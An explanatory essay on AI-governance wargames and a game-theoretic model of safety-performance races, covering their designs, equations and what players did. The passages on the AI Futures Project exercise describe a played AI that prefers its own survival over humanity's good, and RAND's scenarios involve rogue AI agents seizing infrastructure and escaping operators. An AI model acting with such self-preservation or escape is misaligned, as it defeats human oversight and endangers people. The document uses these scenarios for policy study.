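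The facilitator also influenced whether the attack happened. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator told him, in a private call, that other countries would condone the use of force. Alphabet's player had wanted to do his research in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked. The facilitator wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether the research stayed hidden, but he hadn't expected the move. If the research had stayed hidden, China would have had no reason to attack that turn.

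The facilitator also decides what happens in the rest of the world. In this game, that included riots in the United States, a presidential election, a naval clash off Taiwan, and progress by companies that had no player. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find it challenging to judge so many kinds of action in real time, since the game covers speculative AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. Three people ran the 43 games in their study. One had a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, another had one in computer science, and the third had written his on forecasting transformative AI. They compared notes and adjusted the game as they went, which probably made their rulings more consistent but also less independent.

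The rules fix the order of technologies, the number of actions and the conditions for winning. The facilitator decides how hard an unusual action is, what happens if it succeeds and how everyone outside the room responds. A critic can read the rules beforehand and object to a three-point threshold, but needs a record of the session to object to a facilitator's ruling, and facilitators filled in the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games.

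### From free-form play to the policy tree

Facilitators used to have more control over the game. For the first two years, there was no technology tree or scoring, and the facilitator determined the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator. Players chose their own roles, such as minister, military officer, campaigner or United Nations official. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Facilitators tried several ways of preparing players, including private meetings of 15 to 30 minutes with each one before the session.

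Players were to behave realistically without being too cautious. Avin and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that about one action in ten should be something the player considers only 10 per cent likely. This lets some unusual events into the story, which AI 2027's writers found difficult.

One such game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent. A universal basic income kept most people content, and China was about to found a city of 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and informed sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. In this format, the facilitator makes up details such as the unemployment figure or develops them from the players' suggestions, rather than taking them from an economic model.

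Free-form games vary so much that they are hard to compare, which was one reason for the five-day design workshop in 2019. The workshop produced the fixed teams, the technology tree, the limited supply of talent and a score called "world chaos" for global instability of every kind. According to CSER, fixing these elements in advance made sessions more consistent, allowed more kinds of people to take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

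It also created new problems. Avin and colleagues saw that the number of research options could overwhelm players, who then picked one at random, settled for the first that seemed good enough or headed straight for a distant technology. They thought people facing rapid AI progress might behave like this, but accepted that the rules were part of the cause. Other players worked around the system by proposing products or organisations that were not on any card.

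A second workshop followed in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the designers to move the game onto Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, where they began testing in April. The online version introduced the two-lane tree, the preset concerns and the formal conditions for victory and collective defeat. When groups began to meet in person again in 2022, they kept using the digital materials on laptops and phones. The facilitators found that people in the same room paid more attention and came up with more creative actions. They also found the story easier to track without having to follow several video calls and a stream of private messages. They do not think these differences changed the course of the stories.

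In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research on governing the most advanced AI systems. Judging by the name, players now have a preset chart of policies alongside the chart of technologies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered this change significant enough to exclude games with the policy tree from their study, so the 43 games they studied used an older design than the one a group might play today.

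A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022, and the team has trained more facilitators since 2023. CSER lists five versions for different audiences: an online game, a tabletop game, an educational board game, a free-form game for large groups, and another free-form game for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The loose format of 2017 is therefore still used alongside the structured one. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players around a table covered in cards and dice.

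### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND's Day After AGI games have no scores, dice or rival teams. Instead, 10 to 16 people work as one group for two hours, advising the US president on a crisis that RAND has written in advance. The format comes from an older RAND method called "the Day After".

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the US government will make much of its policy on AGI in response to particular incidents, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to legislate for everything beforehand. Officials can still prepare, and the games are meant to find out which questions they would need to answer in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had and which plans somebody should have written already.

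In the runs that Smith and colleagues report, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet members and senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. RAND asks for only light role-play. A player acting as treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary. In other runs, players keep their own identities and draw on their own experience.

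In the first turn of the scenario Robot Insurgency, for example, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack. An unknown attacker has taken control of vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Players can question the expert, then discuss what the government should try to achieve and consider options their fictional staff have prepared.

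The second turn takes place a week later. The committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and that they are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. Their motives are unknown. The players make new recommendations and look back at their first ones. Some groups finish with "backcasting", in which they work backwards from the disaster to ask what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

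The crisis is set only 12 to 18 months after the session, and players assume that politics, technology and infrastructure weaknesses are much as they are today unless briefed otherwise. They don't have to imagine the 2030s and can discuss agencies and laws they know, which is useful when the players are officials.

RAND has already written the second turn, so nothing the players recommend in the first can change it. If one group proposes to disconnect the power grid and another proposes to threaten China, both will hear the same news a week later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would probably class this as a "decision game", their term for a short exercise in which people respond to a prompt and their answers have little or no effect on what happens next. The facilitator does not have to judge whether a plan would work, which largely removes the problem of hasty rulings, but the players never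 find out whether their plan would have failed.

The fixed script makes it easier to compare groups. Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over about two months in 2025. The comparison between those runs is still loose, because the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the options each time to sharpen the discussion, and the mix of officials and analysts varied. They hope to look for trends once they have run a single scenario enough times.

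RAND's analysts make their judgements after the game. From notetakers' records of what the players said, they pick out the issues that most shaped the discussion and any capabilities that the players never asked for but whose usefulness the conversation implied. Their own views can influence these choices. The script affects the findings too. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and one of their main findings is that players urgently wanted to know it. The more useful part of that finding is the players' reason, which was that the right responses to China and to a rogue AI would interfere with each other.

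Robot Insurgency is one of several scenarios. Girven, writing in the newsletter of the RAND centre that runs the games, mentions another called Cyber Surprise and plans to draw lessons from all of them together.

The same centre built Tsunami, a game about relations between countries rather than a single emergency. Players deal with the development of AGI and its introduction into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to explore how national leaders might make these decisions about AGI and how AGI might change relations between their countries. Tsunami is closer in subject to Intelligence Rising than to the Day After games, where all the players advise one government.

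### The AI Futures Project's exercise

AI is one of the players in the AI Futures Project's exercise, whereas in Intelligence Rising and the Day After games it is something that people build or respond to.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session in which he played this part. About a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented the whole AI safety community. The organisers had chosen players with experience in fields such as AI and national security, and each player tried to achieve their character's goals.

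Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. The shorter period suits a story in which AI systems improve from month to month. AI abilities grow at the pace forecast in AI 2027, with no dice rolls to determine whether research succeeds, and the players decide how to respond.

Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The designers leave this to chance because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably want what their makers intend, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. Adler rolled badly, and his AI, though not malicious, would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. The designers also decide which rolls produce which values, which sets how often players will face an AI that is willing to act against them.

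In Intelligence Rising, players learn whether a transformative system is safe when somebody finishes it, and an unsafe one ends the game. In Adler's session, the AI had its values from the start, and the person playing it spent the following rounds working out how to act on them. That person can make promises, offer help or wait for a better moment. This lets the other players practise dealing with an AI that has its own plans, which they can't do when a single roll decides whether it is safe.

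The obvious weakness is that a human has to play something more intelligent than any human. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. If the human side outwits the AI in a session, that is therefore little evidence that people could do so in reality. A win for the AI is more informative, because a smarter system could presumably think of any plan that Adler could, but somebody still has to judge whether the plan would succeed.

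The facilitator has to adjudicate the players' actions, and this can become a bottleneck. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* recalled playing one of the project's games for more than six hours. The commenter had also tried a similar 90-minute game and thought it might have taught about as much. In both, the commenter wanted accurate responses to the players' more creative strategies, but the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised decisions. This is one person's impression, though it matches what Gruetzemacher and colleagues say about adjudicating in real time.

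Other groups have borrowed the format. *AGI animals wargame* describes a game for animal advocates. The organisers first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. They then wrote a new starting scenario, added roles such as meat producers, alternative-protein companies and funders, and settled on four rounds in three hours. The method of play evidently doesn't depend on the plot of AI 2027. But whoever writes the starting scenario still decides what the players have to take for granted, and these organisers said their own forecast was amateur.

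### The designs compared

The table compares Intelligence Rising in its structured form with the Robot Insurgency version of Day After AGI and the exercise that Adler played.

| | Intelligence Rising | Day After AGI | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About four hours | Two hours | An afternoon; more than six hours in one account |
| Roles | Two governments and two companies | One committee advising the US president | About a dozen, including US leaders and the AI itself |
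| Who adjudicates | The facilitator, with dice and scores | Nobody, because the recommendations do not take effect | The facilitator |
| Do choices change later events? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed in advance | The order of technologies, preset concerns, and conditions for winning and losing | The whole crisis, in two turns | The starting situation and the pace of AI progress |

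## Modeling Cooperation's interactive model of AI competition

A mathematical model of competition replaces the players of a role-play game with equations. The modeller assumes what each competitor wants and calculates the choice that serves it best. This removes most of the human detail, but it lets a user change one assumption, keep the others fixed and see how the outcome changes. Nobody can do that cleanly with a game, because no two groups of players are alike.

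Modeling Cooperation has published one such model as a web app called SPT Model. SPT stands for "safety-performance tradeoff", the assumption that making an AI system more capable makes it harder to keep safe at a given cost. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe created the model and described it in a working paper in August 2022. Trager co-directs the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, and Bova belongs to Modeling Cooperation.

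### What the group does

Modeling Cooperation is a small, independent group of software engineers and researchers who build formal models and software about AI competition. They began working together in 2019, after taking part in the AI Safety Camp programme. The group does not run role-play games, but according to its funding appeal, *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*, its main project is now the software behind one, Intelligence Rising. The group says that about 1,000 people have taken part in Intelligence Rising workshops over five years, and that its software has automated some of the facilitators' work for the last two.

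The group's earlier research includes *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), on a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. A company that would receive part of a rival's profits has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival. Since the app came out in 2022, the group seems to have worked mostly on software. The appeal lists as "upcoming" the group's next study, on what happens when somebody reveals secret information about AI risks.

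### A breakthrough that leaves the risk unchanged

The app starts with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all of them, and explain it to every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies release a few years later are just as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses risk compensation to explain why a breakthrough that could make AI safer might not do so. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. For example, a driver who puts on a seat belt may drive a little faster. The extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but in a competition it can cancel all of it, because a company that uses the breakthrough only to make its system safer may lose to a rival that uses it to build a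 more powerful one.

The app shows this as a curve of the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. Every company picks a point on the curve. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. Companies then move along the new curve towards higher performance and lower safety, and if they move far enough, they end up with as much risk as before.

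Competitors can end up there even if they would all prefer a safer outcome. An online essay on a related model, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, illustrates this with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can take a risky step that triples its payoff but adds a 50 per cent chance that both companies get nothing. If neither takes the step, each gets 1. If only one does, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both do, there is a one in four chance that nothing goes wrong, so each can expect 3 × ¼ = 0.75. Each company does better by taking the step whatever the other does, but when both take it, each can expect less than if neither had.

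### The equations

The equations used here come from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which describes a model closely related to the app's. Two of the three researchers also worked on the app's model. The app's functions may differ from the paper's, and the app includes a limit on performance that the paper leaves out.

Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The results are

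p = B · Xₚᵝ

s = A · Xₛᵅ · p⁻ᶿ

where p is the performance of the competitor's system and s measures its safety. The other symbols are fixed numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | How productive computing power is when spent on performance |
| A | How productive it is when spent on safety; a safety breakthrough raises A |
| β and α | How fast performance and safety grow with computing power; at 0.5, four times the computing power gives twice the result |
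| θ | The strength of the tradeoff; at 1, doubling performance halves s, and at 0, performance has no effect on safety |

Jensen and colleagues define s as the odds that the competitor does not cause a disaster. The competitor therefore avoids causing one with probability s/(1 + s), which is 75 per cent when s is 3.

A competitor's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. In the basic version of the model, any competitor can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race. The chance that nobody does, σ, is therefore every competitor's s/(1 + s) multiplied together. Each competitor wants to maximise

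u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

The first term is the chance of winning without a disaster, with the prize set at 1. In the second term, d is the harm a disaster would do to this competitor, on the same scale. The last term is what the competitor spends on computing power, at a price of r per unit. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

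### A worked example

This example uses invented values to keep the arithmetic simple. Two identical competitors seek a prize of $100 million. The parameters α, β, θ and B are all 1, and d is 0, so a competitor loses only its chance of the prize if there is a disaster. The odds s then equal A multiplied by the ratio of safety spending to performance spending.

When A = 1, each competitor spends $7.4 million on safety and $3.7 million on performance in equilibrium. That makes s = 2, so each avoids a disaster with probability 2/3, and the chance of a disaster is 1 − (2/3)² = 56 per cent.

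Now a breakthrough makes safety spending three times as productive, so A = 3. If both competitors kept their spending the same, s would rise to 6 and the chance of a disaster would fall to 1 − (6/7)² = 27 per cent. But they can now raise performance with a smaller loss of safety, so they want more performance. In the new equilibrium, each spends $7.0 million on safety and $7.0 million on performance. This gives s = 3 and a 44 per cent chance of disaster. The extra performance does not help either competitor win, because both have added the same amount and each still has half of the total.

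For any A and d, with the other values unchanged, the equilibrium satisfies

s(s − 1 − 4d) = (2 + 4d)A.

For example, when d = 0 and A = 3, s = 3 satisfies the equation because 3 × 2 = 2 × 3. The table compares three breakthroughs using this equation.

| Cost of disaster, d | Change in A | Chance of disaster before | After, if spending stayed the same | After competitors adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
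| 0 | 1 to 3 | 56% | 27% | 44% |
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 51% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 30.0% | 17% | 29.5% |

In the bottom row, where each competitor fears a disaster as much as it values winning, doubling the productivity of safety spending hardly changes the risk. When A is small, s stays just above 1 + 4d, which is 5 in this case. Competitors hold their systems at roughly those odds by keeping performance low, and when safety spending becomes more productive, they use nearly all of the gain to raise performance. As A grows, they keep more of the gain as safety, but in this version of the model a 1 per cent increase in A never improves the odds by more than half a per cent.

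### When a breakthrough reduces the risk

In the app, whether a safety improvement reduces risk depends on how close the companies are to a "performance boundary", the level at which higher performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't turn a safety gain into performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. When companies are far from the boundary, they still have room to raise performance, and a small safety improvement may achieve nothing. The app plots total safety against the cost of making a high-performing system safe. As that cost falls, total safety stays flat until companies reach the boundary, then starts to rise.

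A limit on performance has a similar effect in the worked example. If neither competitor can spend more than the original $3.7 million on performance, each cuts its safety spending to about $5.9 million after the breakthrough, and the chance of a disaster falls to 32 per cent instead of 44. The cuts in safety spending undo only a little of the gain.

Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies are probably at the boundary already. More careful companies have been holding back and may respond to a small improvement by holding back less. The same pattern appears without any boundary in the bottom two rows of the table, where doubling A lowers the risk by three percentage points if d is 0 and by only half a point if d is 1. But the careful pair is still much safer, with a 29.5 per cent chance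 of disaster against 68 per cent for the careless pair.

The model can also produce a breakthrough that raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

### What moving the parameters can teach

In the app, a user sets the parameters for two scenarios and compares them on the same graphs, where the same breakthrough can succeed in one and fail in the other. By changing one number at a time, the user can also find the value at which the result changes. A reader of AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, cannot find out what would have happened if solving the alignment problem had made OpenBrain's systems twice as expensive to build.

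Modeling Cooperation suggests three other cases to look for in the app:

- A safety improvement that does not carry over to more powerful systems can reduce risk, since companies lose it if they raise performance.
- Improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk.
- If the leader is at the performance boundary, helping the company behind it can reduce risk.

All three depend on who gets the improvement or where it works, which the opening story about a breakthrough shared with everyone leaves out.

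Jensen and colleagues also vary the price of computing power. If both competitors multiply all their computing power by c, their odds s are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, that exponent is negative, so cheaper computing makes both systems less safe. When θ is below α/β, cheaper computing makes them safer. A policymaker who wants to make AI chips more expensive to improve safety is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that θ is greater than α/β. A separate model from 2026 also suggests that restricting resources can backfire. In that model, giving competitors more resources may improve safety when there are few of them, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

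A very large subsidy to one competitor can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized competitor can afford to be careful. But a small subsidy to a competitor that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can raise the risk. The rival takes less care in order to keep up, and the more careful competitor may be unable to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, so these results are not mathematically proven.

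A user can learn from all this which facts would matter, but not what they are. According to the essay about ShallowMind and ClosedAI, the model cannot supply the right values for α, β and θ. "Safety-performance steepness", the number a user changes in the app to represent a breakthrough, also has no agreed real-world measure. *Notes on risk compensation*, a blog post that uses AI as its running example, leaves open whether risk compensation is large or small in AI. The app makes it easy to believe that a safety breakthrough could fail, but it does not show that one would.

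### How much depends on the assumptions

The most basic assumption is that safety and performance conflict, but Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative. They give self-driving cars as an example. Few people would buy one that drives well but often crashes, so its maker has to provide both performance and safety. If customers demand safe AI in the same way, competition could make companies more careful.

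The model also assumes that each competitor calculates its best choice and expects the others to do the same. Real companies contain people who disagree, misjudge the odds or refuse a profitable gamble, and the human players in Intelligence Rising do not always race. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Modeling Cooperation defends simulation workshops by citing Green and Armstrong's role-play experiments, in which the role-players also predicted real decisions better than game theorists did. The safety-performance model is game theory, so those experiments are a reason to doubt it as a forecast of what companies will do.

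An independent model with different equations also supports the idea that one careful company cannot stay much more careful than its rivals. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology before using it against one another. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. However, both models assume rational players.

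#### What competitors know about each other

The competitors in Jensen and colleagues' model know everything about one another, including any mistaken beliefs, whereas real companies hide their progress. In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compared races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to the competitor that has them, or public. Making capabilities public could keep a company from cutting corners in the mistaken belief that it is behind, but two companies that discover they are close may both cut corners to get ahead.

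Which effect is stronger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable competitor wins. If luck largely determines the winner, competitors gain very little by taking risks, so the race is safe whatever they know. A moderately decisive race is most dangerous when knowledge is private. Public knowledge is the most dangerous only when the more capable side is very likely to win. So a model that assumes full information may exaggerate the danger of a highly decisive race and understate the danger of a less decisive one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

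#### More than one decision

In the equations above, everyone chooses only once, whereas real competitors can wait, learn and respond to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states over many periods. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by one at the end of each period. In every period, it chooses whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so it can benefit from waiting, which the earlier equations leave out.

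The model also includes the states' hostility, or "enmity". If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a hostile state finds losing almost as bad. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon, which Britain would probably not take risks to match but Russia might.

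One of their numerical examples shows a more worrying version of the app's puzzle. With e at 0.3, one state ahead and the other behind, they varied the risk of a disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20 per cent, both states can settle on waiting. If it is below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium they find is for both to deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 per cent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. A much larger improvement would make the race safer again.

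More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. But it makes safety research more likely to help, because hostile states are already using the most dangerous versions and have less caution to give up. The app shows a similar effect for careless companies at the performance boundary.

Enmity also affects whether a close race is dangerous. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to win, so the risk falls once it catches up. Keeping a rival behind could therefore be safe with one country and dangerous with another.

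A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

### Who uses the app, and what they learn

Modeling Cooperation built the app for researchers and decision-makers. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, presents the same puzzle to visitors. Modeling Cooperation says doctoral students studying AI competition have used its tools, and argues that there is "no substitute" for exploring a model oneself.

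There appears to be no published evaluation of what users learn from the app. A simple one would have half the participants use the app and half read an explanation of the same model, then ask everyone to predict the effect of a safety breakthrough under new conditions. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether changing the parameters teaches people more than reading about them, or whether users remember only that safety research can fail and forget when it does. The group acknowledges a similar gap in its work on games, saying it is "genuinely hard to measure" whether simulation workshops have a lasting effect on decisions.

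## What players did, and what that shows about the world

Unlike the SPT app, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, a game produces a different story with each group. Anyone who wants to learn about the world from games therefore has to look for patterns across many sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this for 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024, and published the results in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

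A recurring pattern may reflect something real, such as a strong incentive for AI companies to race. It may also come from who played or from the rules of the game.

### How the facilitators studied their own games

The evidence is mainly what three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, remembered. They were encouraged to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured. They did so for 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of them. At least 15 or so games therefore have neither a form nor a report.

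Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own sessions as a reminder. Each facilitator separately listed what policymakers need to know, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views. Saeri then led a session in which they put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted the notes into groups and named each group. The recurring storylines fell into twelve groups.

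Listing answers separately made it harder for one person's impressions to dominate. But the procedure involves no counting, and the paper gives most frequencies in words such as "often" or "in quite a few games". Dramatic sessions may also be overrepresented, since a game that ended in nuclear war is easier to recall three years later than one in which little happened.

The players were an unusual group too. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry a lot about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or other non-profits, seven university courses, six student groups and four AI companies. The paper's list of clients has no category for governments, though it counts three groups as "other". At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development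 or governance, and such people were the majority of players in at least 25 games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It could also have made the stories more alike, because people who have read a lot about AI races arrive with an idea of how one would go and may act it out.

### Races between companies

When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They recruited each other's researchers and chose projects that would speed up their later research. They told both governments how important safety was, but assigned most of their own researchers to other work until late in the game.

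Real AI companies do compete for researchers, so the pattern is plausible. But the designers set the game up to produce a race by default, so the pattern mainly shows that the design works.

A more informative result is that the government teams rarely got ahead of the companies. Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or working on radically transformative AI, some government players were still dealing with misinformation and data rules. The facilitators often saw these players struggle to think of effective regulation. This could be a warning about real governments, which have often been slow to regulate new technology, or it could be a result of the game's format, which gave two or three people half an hour and two actions to do the work of a whole administration.

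### Espionage

Teams stole AI models or research secrets so often that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the most common events in all the games. Victims often found out only near the end, when a lead they had built over the whole session disappeared. Late in the game, one bloc often had the best AI research while the other had the most cyber power, which made theft especially tempting.

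The rules encourage all of this through cyber scores, secret actions and automated hacking tools on the technology tree. The scores and dice decide whether a theft succeeds, whereas a real theft would depend on the company's security and the spies' skill. The games give players a vivid reason to care about security, but the number of thefts in them is weak evidence of how often real ones would succeed.

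### Blocs by nation

Players usually divided into an American bloc and a Chinese one. The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, choosing their actions together, although facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The US government had to persuade its companies to cooperate, often by offering favourable regulation, and they still acted without its knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did with their government.

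No rule required this difference, so it probably came from the players' own assumptions. Most came from the United States and Europe, and many were much less comfortable playing China or a Chinese company than a Western one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that players who felt confident in a role did not necessarily portray it accurately. Even US citizens found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. The close Chinese bloc may be realistic, or it may reflect a Western idea of how China works. Running the same game with Chinese officials and businesspeople would be one way to find out.

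The facilitators' rulings also affected the results. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators usually required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The paper reports that nationalisation is easier in China and that this often gives China an advantage. The facilitators had assumed this when they ruled on the attempts, so the games can't confirm it, though it may well be true.

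### Late and fragile agreements

Governments often began to negotiate seriously only when someone was close to completing radically transformative AI. Under that time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that suited both sides. When they did sign a hurried agreement, a team often broke it. Some games ended in cyberattacks or fighting.

In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, and it was one with a lot of AI researchers.

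This sounds like strong evidence that people break such treaties, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose that four teams sign and each has an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent.

So an observer would see "usually at least one" cheat even if most teams kept their word. This matters in reality because one cheat can be enough to wreck a treaty, but it doesn't show that most players were dishonest.

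The rules also make cheating attractive. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the facilitators think the game is implicitly zero-sum, although the rules do not say so. After the last turn, nobody can punish a team that broke its promise, whereas real governments expect to deal with each other for decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. But the session lasts only about four hours, so the players themselves have little time to build trust.

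### No delay at the end

According to the study, no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. Many of the players knew a lot about AI safety, and teams playing companies had often spent the session warning others about it.

If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and none had delayed, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of delay was below about 7 per cent. But that rate would apply only to similar people playing this game. A team wins by deploying a safe system, a rival may be about to deploy its own, and the session is nearly over. The players also know that nobody will die if they roll badly, and some are probably curious to see what happens.

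Players sometimes stopped earlier, before anyone had built AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. The facilitators recall that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such caution may be less realistic. This suggests that people may find it easier to stop before a system exists than to leave a finished one unused, a hypothesis that researchers could test.

The claim may also depend on what counts as a delay. In the online game described earlier, the Chinese team spent years checking its system before the final roll. Either that game is not among the 43, or the facilitators did not count the checks as a delay over an imminent danger.

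### Other patterns, and the rules behind them

The table gives four more patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report.

| What the facilitators saw | How the game contributed | What may be worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Several teams often completed radically transformative AI in the same final turn | All the moves in a two-year turn take effect together, so a lead of a few months disappears | Each system needs its own safety roll. If two teams each have a 70 per cent chance, both pass only 49 per cent of the time |
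| In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader | Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the military and cyber scores give it a means of attack | A state might attack because it sees a rival's AI as a threat to its survival, even if the AI is safe |
| Elections distracted the US team and upset its agreements, while China acted more consistently | The US team faces an election every two turns, and the paper describes no equivalent for China | An AI treaty might need to survive a change of president |
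| In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to affect who had computing power | The facilitators assumed that new chip factories in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027, not 2028 | Losing the factories slowed Western companies but did not stop them |

The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game fast, and were surprised by how close it came to real progress up to 2024. They judged this themselves, without scoring particular predictions, and a close match would be evidence about their technology tree, not about anything the players did. The same paper acknowledges an important miss, which is that the game follows large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while smaller companies ended up producing the most innovative AI.

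### What RAND's players recommended

RAND writes the whole crisis for its Day After AGI games beforehand, so players can't start a war or cheat on a treaty. RAND reports what players recommended and what they said they lacked. Girven calls the reports "a growing body of evidence" about human reasoning. Three findings recur: some players are willing to escalate, players struggle to identify the attacker, and they find that nobody has written the plans they need.

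#### Escalation

Escalation was most prominent in Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. In this scenario, China has an AI system that repairs weaknesses in the country's computer networks so quickly that American spies are losing their access. A wave of cyberattacks then hits the US economy and Taiwan. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access while they could. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it", and some suggested trying to steal the model.

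RAND wrote the story so that players had limited time to act before losing an advantage for good. Their reaction is evidence of how people reason when they believe they are in that position, but it doesn't show whether AI would put a real president there.

Another scenario shows how much players' recommendations depend on what they already believe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China decides to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the players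 had heard the same briefing, so a different group could have made a different recommendation.

The mix of players varied across RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

#### Attribution

Players also had trouble working out who was responsible for an attack. In Cyber Surprise, the culprit could have been the Chinese government, an AI system that had escaped its operators, or somebody else exploiting the confusion. Smith and colleagues report that because the right response in Robot Insurgency depended on the attacker, some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might control.

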